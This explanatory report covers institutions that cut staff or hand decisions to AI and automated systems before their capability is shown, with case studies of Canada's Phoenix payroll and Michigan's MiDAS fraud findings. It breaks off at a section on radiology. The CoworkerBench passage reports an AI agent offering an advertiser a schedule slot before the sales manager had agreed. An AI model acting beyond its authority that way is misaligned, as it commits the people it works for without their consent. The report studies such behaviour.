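# Institutions That Defer to AI Before It Has Proved Itself

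## What it means to defer to AI on a forecast

An institution defers to AI prematurely when it gives up staff, expertise or control over decisions because it expects an AI system to do the work, before anyone has shown that the system does. Suppose two benefits offices each employ forty claims examiners. The first office runs an AI system alongside its examiners for a year. Each month senior staff recheck a sample of decisions from both, and over the year they find errors in 2% of the system's decisions and 3% of the examiners'. The office then lets fifteen examiners go and keeps twenty-five for appeals, odd cases and spot checks. The managers of the second office watch a vendor's demonstration, read that such systems are improving fast, and let fifteen examiners go in January in anticipation of software due in June. By the following winter the two offices may look identical and use the same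 software, but only the first office's managers knew how it handled their own claims when they made the cuts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has taken the first office's approach to some of its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard Epoch applies to people. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. On a basic chart-making task, however, Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

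Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan found in a global survey that job cuts in anticipation of AI were far more common than cuts after its deployment. They warn employers against the second office's approach. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes them: "Don't make workforce decisions based on AI potential that hasn't been proven yet."

### Demonstrated and projected capability

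Demonstrated capability is what someone has shown a system can do on the actual task, in the actual setting, at a measured error rate. The first office's system has demonstrated capability on that office's own claims, but this would not cover claims from a neighbouring state, which has different forms and rules.

Projected capability is what people expect a system to do later, based on trends, vendor claims or expert forecasts. Some projections are much better grounded than others, and even a careful one can fail to carry over from one kind of work to another. Forecasters often take a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes people, and extend the trend. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tried this analysis on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as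 architecture, animation and data analysis, but it fitted badly. The method assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. That holds fairly well in coding, but the models did no worse on freelance projects that took people longer.

Oversight capacity is the people, skills, records and authority an institution needs to check a system's work, correct it and stop it. Any account of what a system can do should include it, because the error rate that reaches the public depends on the reviewers as well as the system. *READY or Not* (2026) treats deployment as a separate question from raw capability, namely which level of human oversight meets a preset reliability target at the lowest cost, and whether fresh test data confirm that it does. If a system gets 6% of claims wrong and reviewers catch two-thirds of those errors, the office gets 2% wrong, or 200 claims in every 10,000. If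 the office then dismisses the reviewers because its error rate is 2%, the number of wrong claims rises to 600.

Reviewers also help with measurement, because checking live output turns up the difficult, ambiguous cases that make good tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes such test material as scarce. An office that dismisses its reviewers early loses much of its ability to find out how well the system works.

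### What institutions give up

Premature deference takes three forms, which often occur together. The first is restructuring, in which an institution reorganises its departments, budgets or hiring plans around work it expects AI to do. For example, a retailer might close its call centre and move the money to a chatbot that has not yet handled a live call. The second is cutting expertise, in which an institution loses the people who know how the work is done, including the parts nobody wrote down. The Canadian government did this when it dismissed experienced pay staff before its new payroll system, Phoenix, worked. The third is ceding decisions, in which a system's output takes effect without a person's judgment. Michigan's unemployment agency did this when it let an untested system issue findings of fraud. A manager can usually move a budget back the following year, but expertise may take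 many years to rebuild, and a false finding of fraud does harm before anyone corrects it.

Over-trusting a tool already in use is a different mistake from deferring to AI on a forecast, though the two are easy to confuse. One freelance project in the Remote Labor Index required a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A client who accepted the image without opening the model would be over-trusting the tool, and could correct that on the next job by checking the model. A design firm that had dismissed its 3D modellers a year earlier because it expected AI to take over their work would have deferred on a forecast, and might have nobody left who could recognise such faults.

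An institution can defer prematurely to an AI system that does not exist yet, whereas over-trust requires an existing tool. This makes the motive for deferring harder to explain. One possible explanation is anticipatory obedience, a political term for doing what one expects those in power to want before they have ordered anything.

### Why a good score does not settle the matter

Institutions that act early usually have some evidence, most often a benchmark score or a demonstration. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Whether the score means anything for a given job depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete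 real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One example in the paper is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The review covers benchmarks published up to 2024, and newer ones draw more heavily on professional work.

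Realistic tasks help, but a public score can still mislead a buyer. Mercor, a company that supplies training and test data to AI developers, added its own tasks to a public benchmark of professional work across 44 occupations. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public version and 62.9% on the extended one. The new tasks may simply be harder, so the drop alone proves little, but the ranking of models also changed. Among five leading models, Fable 5 scored lowest on the public version, at 78.6%, and highest on the extended version, at 65.3%, so a firm relying on the public scores would have passed over the model that did best on the extended version.

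A larger gap arises because most benchmarks leave out organisational difficulty. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) defines technical difficulty as how hard a task is once the worker has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty arises when the worker has to obtain those things from other people. In the paper's example, a human resources employee must work out the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources disagree, some of the information is confidential, and a deadline is approaching. Of the 522 prominent benchmarks the paper examined, only 118 (23%) even claim to cover any organisational condition of this sort.

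*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests that missing part. An AI agent spends a simulated working day in a job, with mail, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by other language models. There are 100 tasks across 60 occupations, all technically easy, and each agent attempts every task three times. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 84% of tasks at least once and 50% all three times. In one task it worked as a television programming director after a network broadcast had disrupted the schedule. It rebuilt the listings and told the right people, but in two of the three runs it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones.

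The gap between 84% and 50% is a large part of why a demonstration persuades more than it should. A vendor who can choose which run to show can show success on 84 tasks in 100. The customer gets only one run of each working day and can't take back an email that has already gone to an advertiser.

These figures make agents look worse than they would in ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. They also don't show that agents do worse than people. Professionals in the same role scored 26 percentage points below the average agent on technical checks, 21 points below it on most organisational ones, and about the same on discretion and fairness. But that comparison favours the agents, because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed. An office can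 therefore learn little from these results about how an agent would compare with its own experienced staff.

AI agents' scores on simulated office work depend partly on how researchers build the simulation. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks in a prebuilt company and in surroundings made to fit each task. All the agents scored higher in the made-to-fit version. When two experts separately built surroundings for the same task, the pass rate differed by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. If results differ that much between simulations, results in a real workplace may well differ from both by more.

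### How capable AI is in late 2026

The strongest AI systems are very capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. The model also fills in online forms, updates customer records and tests software, and OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and cites the business scholar Ethan Mollick's description of it as "jagged AGI", meaning roughly human-level general intelligence with serious weaknesses in unexpected areas.

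AI models' gaps in ability show up in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated Epoch's exercise with six models, including the two newest, and found that none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5, the best model the Center for AI Safety had tested on the Remote Labor Index by July, matched or beat the paid professional on 15.8% of projects. People are poor at guessing where a model's gaps lie because they differ from a human worker's (*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, 2026). For example, a manager can safely assume that a new hire with a physics degree can lay out a readable chart, but can't assume the same of a model that is good at physics.

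### Premature at the time

The 15.8% figure was 2.5% when the index first appeared, less than a year earlier. Imagine a studio that dismissed its designers at the 2.5% mark because it expected rapid progress. It was right about the progress, and its bet may succeed if the trend continues. The decision was still premature, because that depends on the evidence available at the time, not on how things turned out. Likewise, if the careful benefits office described at the start finds its system failing after a change in the law, that would be bad luck or poor maintenance and would not make the original cut premature.

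Evidence of failure also goes out of date. A system that failed at a job in 2024 may have a successor that does it well in 2026, and an institution that keeps citing the old failure is no better informed than one that relies on a forecast. For example, according to Epoch AI, its researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand over three pieces of work to AI agents, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The agents failed at all three, and Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Being wrong about the date would have done Epoch little harm, because it kept its staff and tested again.

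Whether an institution made an early bet on AI is a separate question from whether the bet was sensible. The second depends on the stakes and on how easily the institution could back out. Five questions help to separate the two judgments, and they apply equally to a government payroll office and a software company.

1. What did people forecast? It matters who made the forecast, for which task and by what date. A company may also name AI as the reason for layoffs it wanted anyway, in which case the forecast explains little.
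2. What had anyone shown by the day of the decision? A trial on the institution's own work counts for far more here than a benchmark score, and later successes do not count at all.
3. What did the institution give up? Job numbers are the easiest part to find. Lost know-how and lost authority to overrule the system seldom appear in a press release.
4. What happened afterwards? Systems arrive together with budget cuts, new rules and changes of management, so a bad result after a cut need not be the software's doing.
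5. What could the institution undo? Some employers can rehire within months. Others find that the people have retired, that the records are unusable, or that the harm fell on outsiders whom no rehiring will compensate.

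## Canada's Phoenix payroll system: experts dismissed before the software worked

Phoenix, the system that has paid Canada's federal employees since 2016, is ordinary payroll software, not AI. It is still a useful case because auditors and officials have published figures on it for ten years. The government eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser jobs before Phoenix worked, and expected to save about C$70 million a year. In June 2025 a senior official, Alex Benay, put the cost of fixing the payroll problems at more than C$5 billion, according to CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025).

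### The forecast

In 2009 the government paid 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies through a 40-year-old system that needed a lot of manual work. About 2,000 pay advisers entered changes such as promotions and parental leave, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, planned to replace the software and move the pay work of 46 departments to a single Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It would replace about 1,200 adviser posts in those departments with 550 posts in Miramichi, 460 of them for advisers. The other 55 departments kept their own advisers, about 800 in all.

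Most of the savings depended on how many employees' files one adviser could handle. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the average before the change was 184. The department forecast 200 after the move to Miramichi and at least 400 once Phoenix was running. The 46 departments had 184,000 employees, exactly 400 for each of the 460 advisers, so the plan left no spare capacity.

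The department began centralising the work in May 2012, seven months before development of Phoenix started, so nobody could yet have shown that the software worked on the government's payroll. The department was able to test the first part of its forecast when it moved 92,000 files to Miramichi while the old system was still running. By July 2015 it knew that advisers there could handle only about 150 files each, fewer than before the move. Many experienced advisers had not moved to Miramichi, and the auditors attributed the shortfall largely to their replacements' lack of training and experience. The department kept its forecast of 400 files per adviser, hired no extra advisers and transferred the other 92,000 files.

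### Cuts to the software and a cancelled pilot

The department had hired IBM to adapt PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll package, for the government. In spring 2012 IBM estimated the cost at $274 million, but the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves spending, had allowed $155 million. Rather than ask for more money, the three executives running the project removed or deferred more than 100 pay functions, left others untested, assigned fewer staff and shortened the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. They made these changes without recalculating the savings.

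The department had listed 984 functions that advisers would need at launch. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada later checked 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed the department's own tests, and the department had not retested them. Nobody had tested the system as a whole. A planned pilot in one department would have done so while the old system still issued the actual pay, but the executives cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. Phoenix still launched in 101 departments.

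In January 2016, fourteen departments also raised significant concerns, including about incomplete and unsuccessful testing. On 11 February, the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system in parallel to compare results. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch. Officials had already told deputy ministers, the civil servants who head departments, that a delay would be risky, partly because, after the early cuts, the government lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system going. Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 in April.

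### What the advisers knew, and one pay case

Federal pay follows more than 80,000 rules, which come from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts. Experienced advisers knew how to apply them to complicated cases, but the department did not draw on that experience when it designed Phoenix. Some of what they knew was probably tacit knowledge, which is unwritten and leaves with the people who have it. *Phoenix Pay Problems* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2017) reports that advisers working after the launch complained that they lacked complete and accurate procedures. They often had to re-enter requests that Phoenix had rejected, without knowing why.

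Acting pay, the higher rate for temporarily doing a superior's job, shows how errors multiplied. Suppose a clerk who earns $2,000 a fortnight fills in for her supervisor at $2,300 a fortnight for eight weeks in autumn 2016. The government owes her an extra $300 for each of four pay periods, or $1,200.

1. Her department sends in the request three weeks after she starts. Departments often sent requests late, but the designers had built Phoenix for changes entered as they happened.
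2. Phoenix cannot process late acting pay automatically, because the executives deferred that function, which arrived only in March 2017. An adviser in Miramichi has to do it by hand.
3. The adviser has a long queue and cannot use parts of Phoenix for about five working days in every ten, because entering certain data while the system calculates pay causes errors.
4. The clerk should see the change in about 30 days. If she waits the average time that auditors found in mid-2017, more than three months, she will be back in her old job before any of the $1,200 arrives.
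5. Her return to the old job is a separate request. If an adviser processes it two pay periods after the first one, Phoenix will have paid her the higher rate twice too often. She then owes the government $600, and someone has to open a third request to recover it.

An adviser in her own department could have asked her manager for the dates and entered the difference. In Miramichi, one short assignment produced three requests and two pay errors. About a quarter of outstanding requests in 2017 concerned acting pay. Even after Phoenix gained the missing function, 40% of acting pay requests still needed some manual work because so many situations were possible. Phoenix also could not automatically apply the complex shift rules for nurses, prison officers and coast guard crews, who made up almost 10% of federal employees.

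Departments were supposed to catch mistakes by reviewing paycheques before they went out. Because their access to Phoenix was restricted, they often had to do this at short notice, in the evening or at weekends, and sometimes could not do it at all. Any error they missed went back to Miramichi as another request.

### The backlog, the cost and the rehiring

By June 2017 more than 150,000 employees were waiting for the Pay Centre to process at least one request, and about 49,000 of them had waited over a year. The auditors found errors in the April pay of 51% of sampled employees, up from 30% a year earlier. Departments reported that the government owed $228 million to 51,000 underpaid employees, while 59,000 overpaid employees owed it $295 million.

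The backlog fell after 2018, grew again and then fell more steadily. The figures below come from the auditors' 2017 report; the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system*, published in March 2026; and Public Services and Procurement Canada, including its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) and an earlier update.

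| Date | Outstanding requests at the Pay Centre | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 41,774 | Auditors |
| January 2016, just before launch | 95,589 | Auditors |
| April 2016 | 206,223 | Auditors |
| June 2017 | 494,534 | Auditors |
| January 2018 (peak) | over 600,000 | Department |
| July 2021 | about 275,000 | Department |
| April 2023 | 410,270 | Auditors |
| September 2025 | 233,653 | Auditors |
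| March 2026 | 206,000 | Department |

The two sets of counts are not strictly comparable. In 2017, for instance, the auditors' total was about 29% higher than the department's, which left out requests it thought had no financial impact. The latest figure includes 74,000 requests still within the normal processing time. But 92,000 were more than a year old, and the department had aimed to have none that old by then. The department puts pay accuracy at 98.4% for 2025, so most employees now get the right pay.

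The forecast savings would have totalled about $700 million over the first ten years. Part of the $5 billion went to ordinary operations, since any payroll system costs money to run. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* puts that year's total at $937.5 million, including at least $57 million for regular pay work. Even if half of the $5 billion had gone to ordinary operations, the rest would be more than three times the forecast savings. According to PSAC's *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement by a public service union, the Treasury Board has recommended ending public reporting of these costs, which may make the comparison harder to update.

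The government began rebuilding its workforce soon after the launch. It opened satellite pay offices, and in spring 2017 it started hiring more staff in Miramichi. In the 2025–26 financial year it spent $318.4 million on the Pay Centre and its advisers, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). That is more than four times the $70 million a year it had expected to save, although part of the money went toward reducing the backlog.

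### The replacement, and AI on the backlog

In May 2025 the government confirmed that it would replace Phoenix with Dayforce, another commercial product. It is now taking several of the precautions it skipped in 2016. Officials rejected a single switchover and accepted the extra cost of running two systems at once. According to the Government of Canada, in November 2025 they began calculating pay for the same employees and pay periods in both systems and comparing the results. Three organisations will move to Dayforce first, in 2027 to 2028.

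The Office of the Auditor General of Canada judged the project well managed so far but saw risks. The government has made slow progress in simplifying its pay rules, so the department is paying for additions to Dayforce to handle them. In January 2026, the department also cut about three years from the schedule. The preliminary cost estimate of over $4.2 billion leaves out important costs departments will bear in the move, and the department has not yet decided how to measure the savings.

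The department has used AI on the backlog more cautiously than it used Phoenix. It first tried an AI assistant on synthetic data, for acting-pay cases more than a year old, and left decisions to the advisers, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada. In a later test, 30 advisers used the assistant to process over 4,300 backlog transactions, the radio station CKOM reported. The assistant supplies some of the knowledge that experienced advisers used to have. In a video from the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, the assistant explains a note about an employee's bilingualism bonus and points to a "10-day rule" and possible manual adjustments.

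The forecasts for this tool are ambitious too. In its summer 2025 progress report, the Government of Canada expected the tool to support 160,000 transactions by June 2026, but had built only 14.38% of the planned capacity. Automation as a whole has not yet replaced much of the advisers' work, handling 28% of transactions in the department's April 2025 figures and 24% in those for March 2026. These figures may understate the assistant's contribution, since the department may count a case as manual when an adviser closes it with AI help.

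In November 2026 the government announced $1 billion for AI in departments and services while still on course to cut the public service by 10% by 2029 (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*). Layoffs and early retirements create pay transactions, which are often complex. PIPSC, a union of public service professionals, has warned that without more staff and support, the cuts could greatly enlarge the backlog.

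### Bad management or a bad forecast?

The auditors called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight" and said the executives had put schedule and budget ahead of making sure the system worked. The deputy minister in charge heard about the project only from those executives, who told him six days before the launch that everything was ready. The department's internal auditors never audited Phoenix. An outside review did find it ready, but the reviewers interviewed only project staff, from a list the executives had approved. The department now attributes the failure to underestimating how hard it would be to change the software and centralise the staff at the same time.

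There is some evidence that the forecast was harmless and that competent managers would have made the plan work. A pilot would probably have exposed many of the defects, and keeping all 1,200 advisers would not have repaired the software. The auditors examined seven departments' use of Phoenix, including two that kept their own advisers instead of relying on Miramichi, and all seven struggled to supply the system with accurate information on time.

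But the Pay Centre was in difficulty before Phoenix was in use. Its backlog more than doubled in the year before the launch, partly because more files were transferred to it. The auditors also found that centralisation was already increasing the backlog and that advisers were complaining of excessive workloads. They did not examine the events that led to centralisation, so their verdict does not rule out the staff cuts as a cause of the problems. The best test would compare the backlogs of the 46 departments that lost their advisers with those of the 55 that kept them, but in 2017 the auditors had no figures for the 55.

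The forecast is also hard to separate from the bad management, because one of the executives' worst decisions was to keep the forecast of 400 files after July 2015, when they knew that advisers could manage only 150. Poor management led the government to launch defective software, but it was because of the forecast that so few experienced people were left to correct the errors and that officials thought they could not wait.

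## Michigan's automated fraud findings: decisions handed to an untested system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, began using a computer system called MiDAS to find claimants guilty of fraud without human review. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015. Its staff later rechecked 40,195 of them and reversed 85%. Michigan's main mistake was to hand over decisions to the system, while Canada's with Phoenix was to dismiss experts too early.

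MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency had written, so it was not AI in the modern sense. The agency gave the system's output legal force with no evidence of how often it was right, and an institution could do the same with a far more capable system.

### The promised savings and the 2012 layoffs

The agency wanted to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. According to Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency aimed to pay only people who qualified, handle claims more efficiently, and cut costs by eliminating more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. MiDAS took 26 months and about $44 million to build.

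The agency cut staff a year before the software arrived. It let 177 temporary workers go in August 2012 and planned to lay off 255 permanent employees in October, which would leave about 800, the Associated Press (2012) reported. Officials expected to save $35 million a year and said that technology and online services would streamline the work. In 2013, with the claims software still unfinished, the agency had not called back any of the laid-off workers, according to *Employers expect little help from the state in battling phony U.I. claims*, an article from the small-business association SBAM.

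MiDAS was probably not the only reason for these cuts. Officials blamed a loss of federal funding, while CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) attributed the cuts to the improving economy. The agency had hired the temporary workers for the recession and would presumably have let them go anyway. The way the agency automated its decisions is therefore stronger evidence than the layoffs that it deferred to MiDAS too soon.

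### What the agency knew before launch

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, helped the agency write its tender, which required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG also advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let the system issue fraud findings by itself. FAST Enterprises built MiDAS around the agency's logic trees.

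The most detailed account of MiDAS's design comes from *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The account mentions no test that compared MiDAS's fraud findings with those of experienced examiners. A more basic flaw was that fraud requires intent, and the court noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether a claimant had meant to mislead the agency.

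At least one insider objected. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice was not followed, according to a second opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

### How a mismatch became a debt

1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' wage reports and flagged any discrepancy. It averaged wages over a whole quarter and assigned the average to every week, a practice called income spreading. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,500. MiDAS converts this to $500 a week for 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of her claim.
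2. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. The form did not set out the facts behind the accusation or warn her that the agency would treat silence as fraud.
3. If she missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if she also stated that she had not meant to give false information.
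4. MiDAS issued the finding, usually at night, and demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. It sent two notices with the same title and form number, neither of which explained why the agency thought she had acted deliberately.
5. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded payment with interest and arranged to intercept her state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

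Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs in the lawsuit, received benefits from March to June 2014. In February 2015 MiDAS posted a questionnaire about unreported wages to her online account. She says she never saw it. Two weeks later MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. Its notice listed earnings of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, which suggests that her income had been spread evenly across them. MiDAS put the overpayment at $362 a week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of four times that, $18,824, for a total of $23,530. The court's opinion prints the total as $24,530. Agency employees had opened the case, but MiDAS moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds.

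Cole says she first learned of the debt in mid-2016, from a statement in the mail. She filed for bankruptcy that October, and in March 2017 she admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency. Her case is good evidence of how MiDAS built an accusation, but not of her innocence.

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it finally reviewed the information he had sent and declared its findings "null and void." It later returned his money.

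### Why the errors lasted nearly two years

Many of the accused did not know about the accusation because they had found work or stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to check an agency account. The law professor Rachael Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that MiDAS also reopened claims from as far back as 2007 and sent notices to out-of-date addresses. The post office returned several letters addressed to another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, while the agency collected $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. People who never saw a finding could not appeal it, and managers could easily take the lack of an appeal as a sign that the finding was right.

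The figures that managers did see looked like success. Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold and that income from fines raised the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. An accurate system that caught previously missed fraud might have produced a similar rise, so the agency needed examiners to recheck a random sample of findings to tell the difference. If 85% of findings were wrong, a sample of only 50 would have revealed about 42 errors.

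The appeals contained warning signs. A state audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Appeals are a skewed sample, since people with a good defence are more likely to appeal. The agency also won only 21% of its other appeals, so its managers may have been used to losing.

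Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, testified that she knew of no serious problem and that MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do." She ordered the shut-off after staff told her MiDAS was finding fraud too often.

### What the human review found

In 2016, staff rechecked the first batch of MiDAS's automated fraud findings and reversed 20,965 of 22,427, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The common claim that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time comes from that batch. The final count, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* puts the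 overall reversal rate at nearly 70%.

| Findings | Rechecked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First automated batch (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| All fully automated findings (final count) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings with some staff involvement (final count) | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings in the final count | 62,784 | 70% (43,928) |

If the first batch is part of the 40,195, staff reversed about three-quarters of the remaining automated findings. Kohl overstates the error by applying the 93% rate to all of the more than 60,000 findings.

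A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, which the US Department of Labor no longer allowed. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were slow to cooperate, so some reversals may have cleared people who were guilty. Even in those cases, the agency had punished the claimant without adequate evidence.

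The 44% reversal rate shows that putting a person in the process was not enough. Staff who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as MiDAS. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. That reluctance may have protected some innocent claimants. Staff involvement may still have prevented some errors, but the cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger to begin with.

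The agency could measure and correct these errors only because it still had people who could decide the cases again. Appeals had settled 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. For the other 93%, someone had to reopen the file, consider intent and sometimes contact the claimant or employer. In 15% of the 6,872 reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and obtained information the agency had lacked. Running MiDAS again would have repeated its errors, because it would have applied the same rules to the same records. If the agency had also dismissed its remaining examiners in 2013, most of the false findings would probably have stood, and nobody would know the 85% figure.

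MiDAS could close a case in seconds, but staff did not finish rechecking its work until August 2017. The agency then began refunding more than $20.8 million. Kohl describes bankruptcies, failed credit checks and lost homes, which refunds could not undo.

### The agency's defence and the lawsuits

The agency's leaders argued that automated fraud decisions were new and that no rule prohibited them. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor warned Moffett-Massey that a fraud finding required a complete investigation and that an automated system could not make one. She answered a week later that staff had spent "countless hours" searching the regulations without finding such a limit. In November the department formally found that the agency had violated federal rules. The district court added that Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine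 the facts.

FAST and CSG argued that the agency alone was responsible because it had set the rules. They had a point, since MiDAS largely worked as designed and the agency's examiners could have applied the same bad rules by hand, though far more slowly. Kohl writes that MiDAS decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had processed in either of the previous two decades. Software faults may also have contributed. Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with importing data from the old mainframe.

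In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. It agreed to keep its new safeguards, including sending fraud findings by post as well as email and delaying collection during an appeal, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

Bauserman had sued the agency in state court in September 2015 for himself and other claimants. The agency argued that they had sued too late, and an appeals court agreed. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the day a claimant first lost property, so Bauserman had sued in time. In July 2022 the court held, 4–3, that people could sue the state for money for violating their constitutional right to due process if no other adequate remedy existed. The main dissent argued that only the legislature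 could create such a right to damages. Kohl cites a January 2024 report that claimants who had been falsely accused would share a $20 million settlement.

The *Cahoo* plaintiffs sued the contractors and individual officials in federal court. The district court allowed claims against two contractors, FAST and CSG, and two officials, Geskey and Moffett-Massey, to go forward. In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the two officials in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* It held that the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law, the standard for holding officials personally liable. By then the district court had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four plaintiffs remained.

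### MiDAS's successor

Michigan now bars fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer and has cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment. The agency kept using MiDAS for other work. Kohl reported after the settlement that the agency still treated some unappealed findings as final and was still garnishing wages to collect on them.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023) reports that in 2022 the agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS for $78 million. The new system, MiUI, went live on 9 November 2026, after the agency closed its offices, phone lines and website for a week to transfer records. Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026) reports that the state plans to automate routine procedures so that staff can spend more time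 on complex claims. By early December MiUI had been running for less than a month, so it is too early to judge its accuracy.

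## Radiology after 2016: a forecast that the profession mostly did not act on

In late 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would soon do better. American hospitals kept training them and now offer more training places than they did then. Managers at Canada's payroll project and Michigan's unemployment agency cut staff or handed over decisions because of a forecast. Radiology mostly kept its experts, even though the forecast about it was more public and came from a more eminent source.

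### What Hinton forecast

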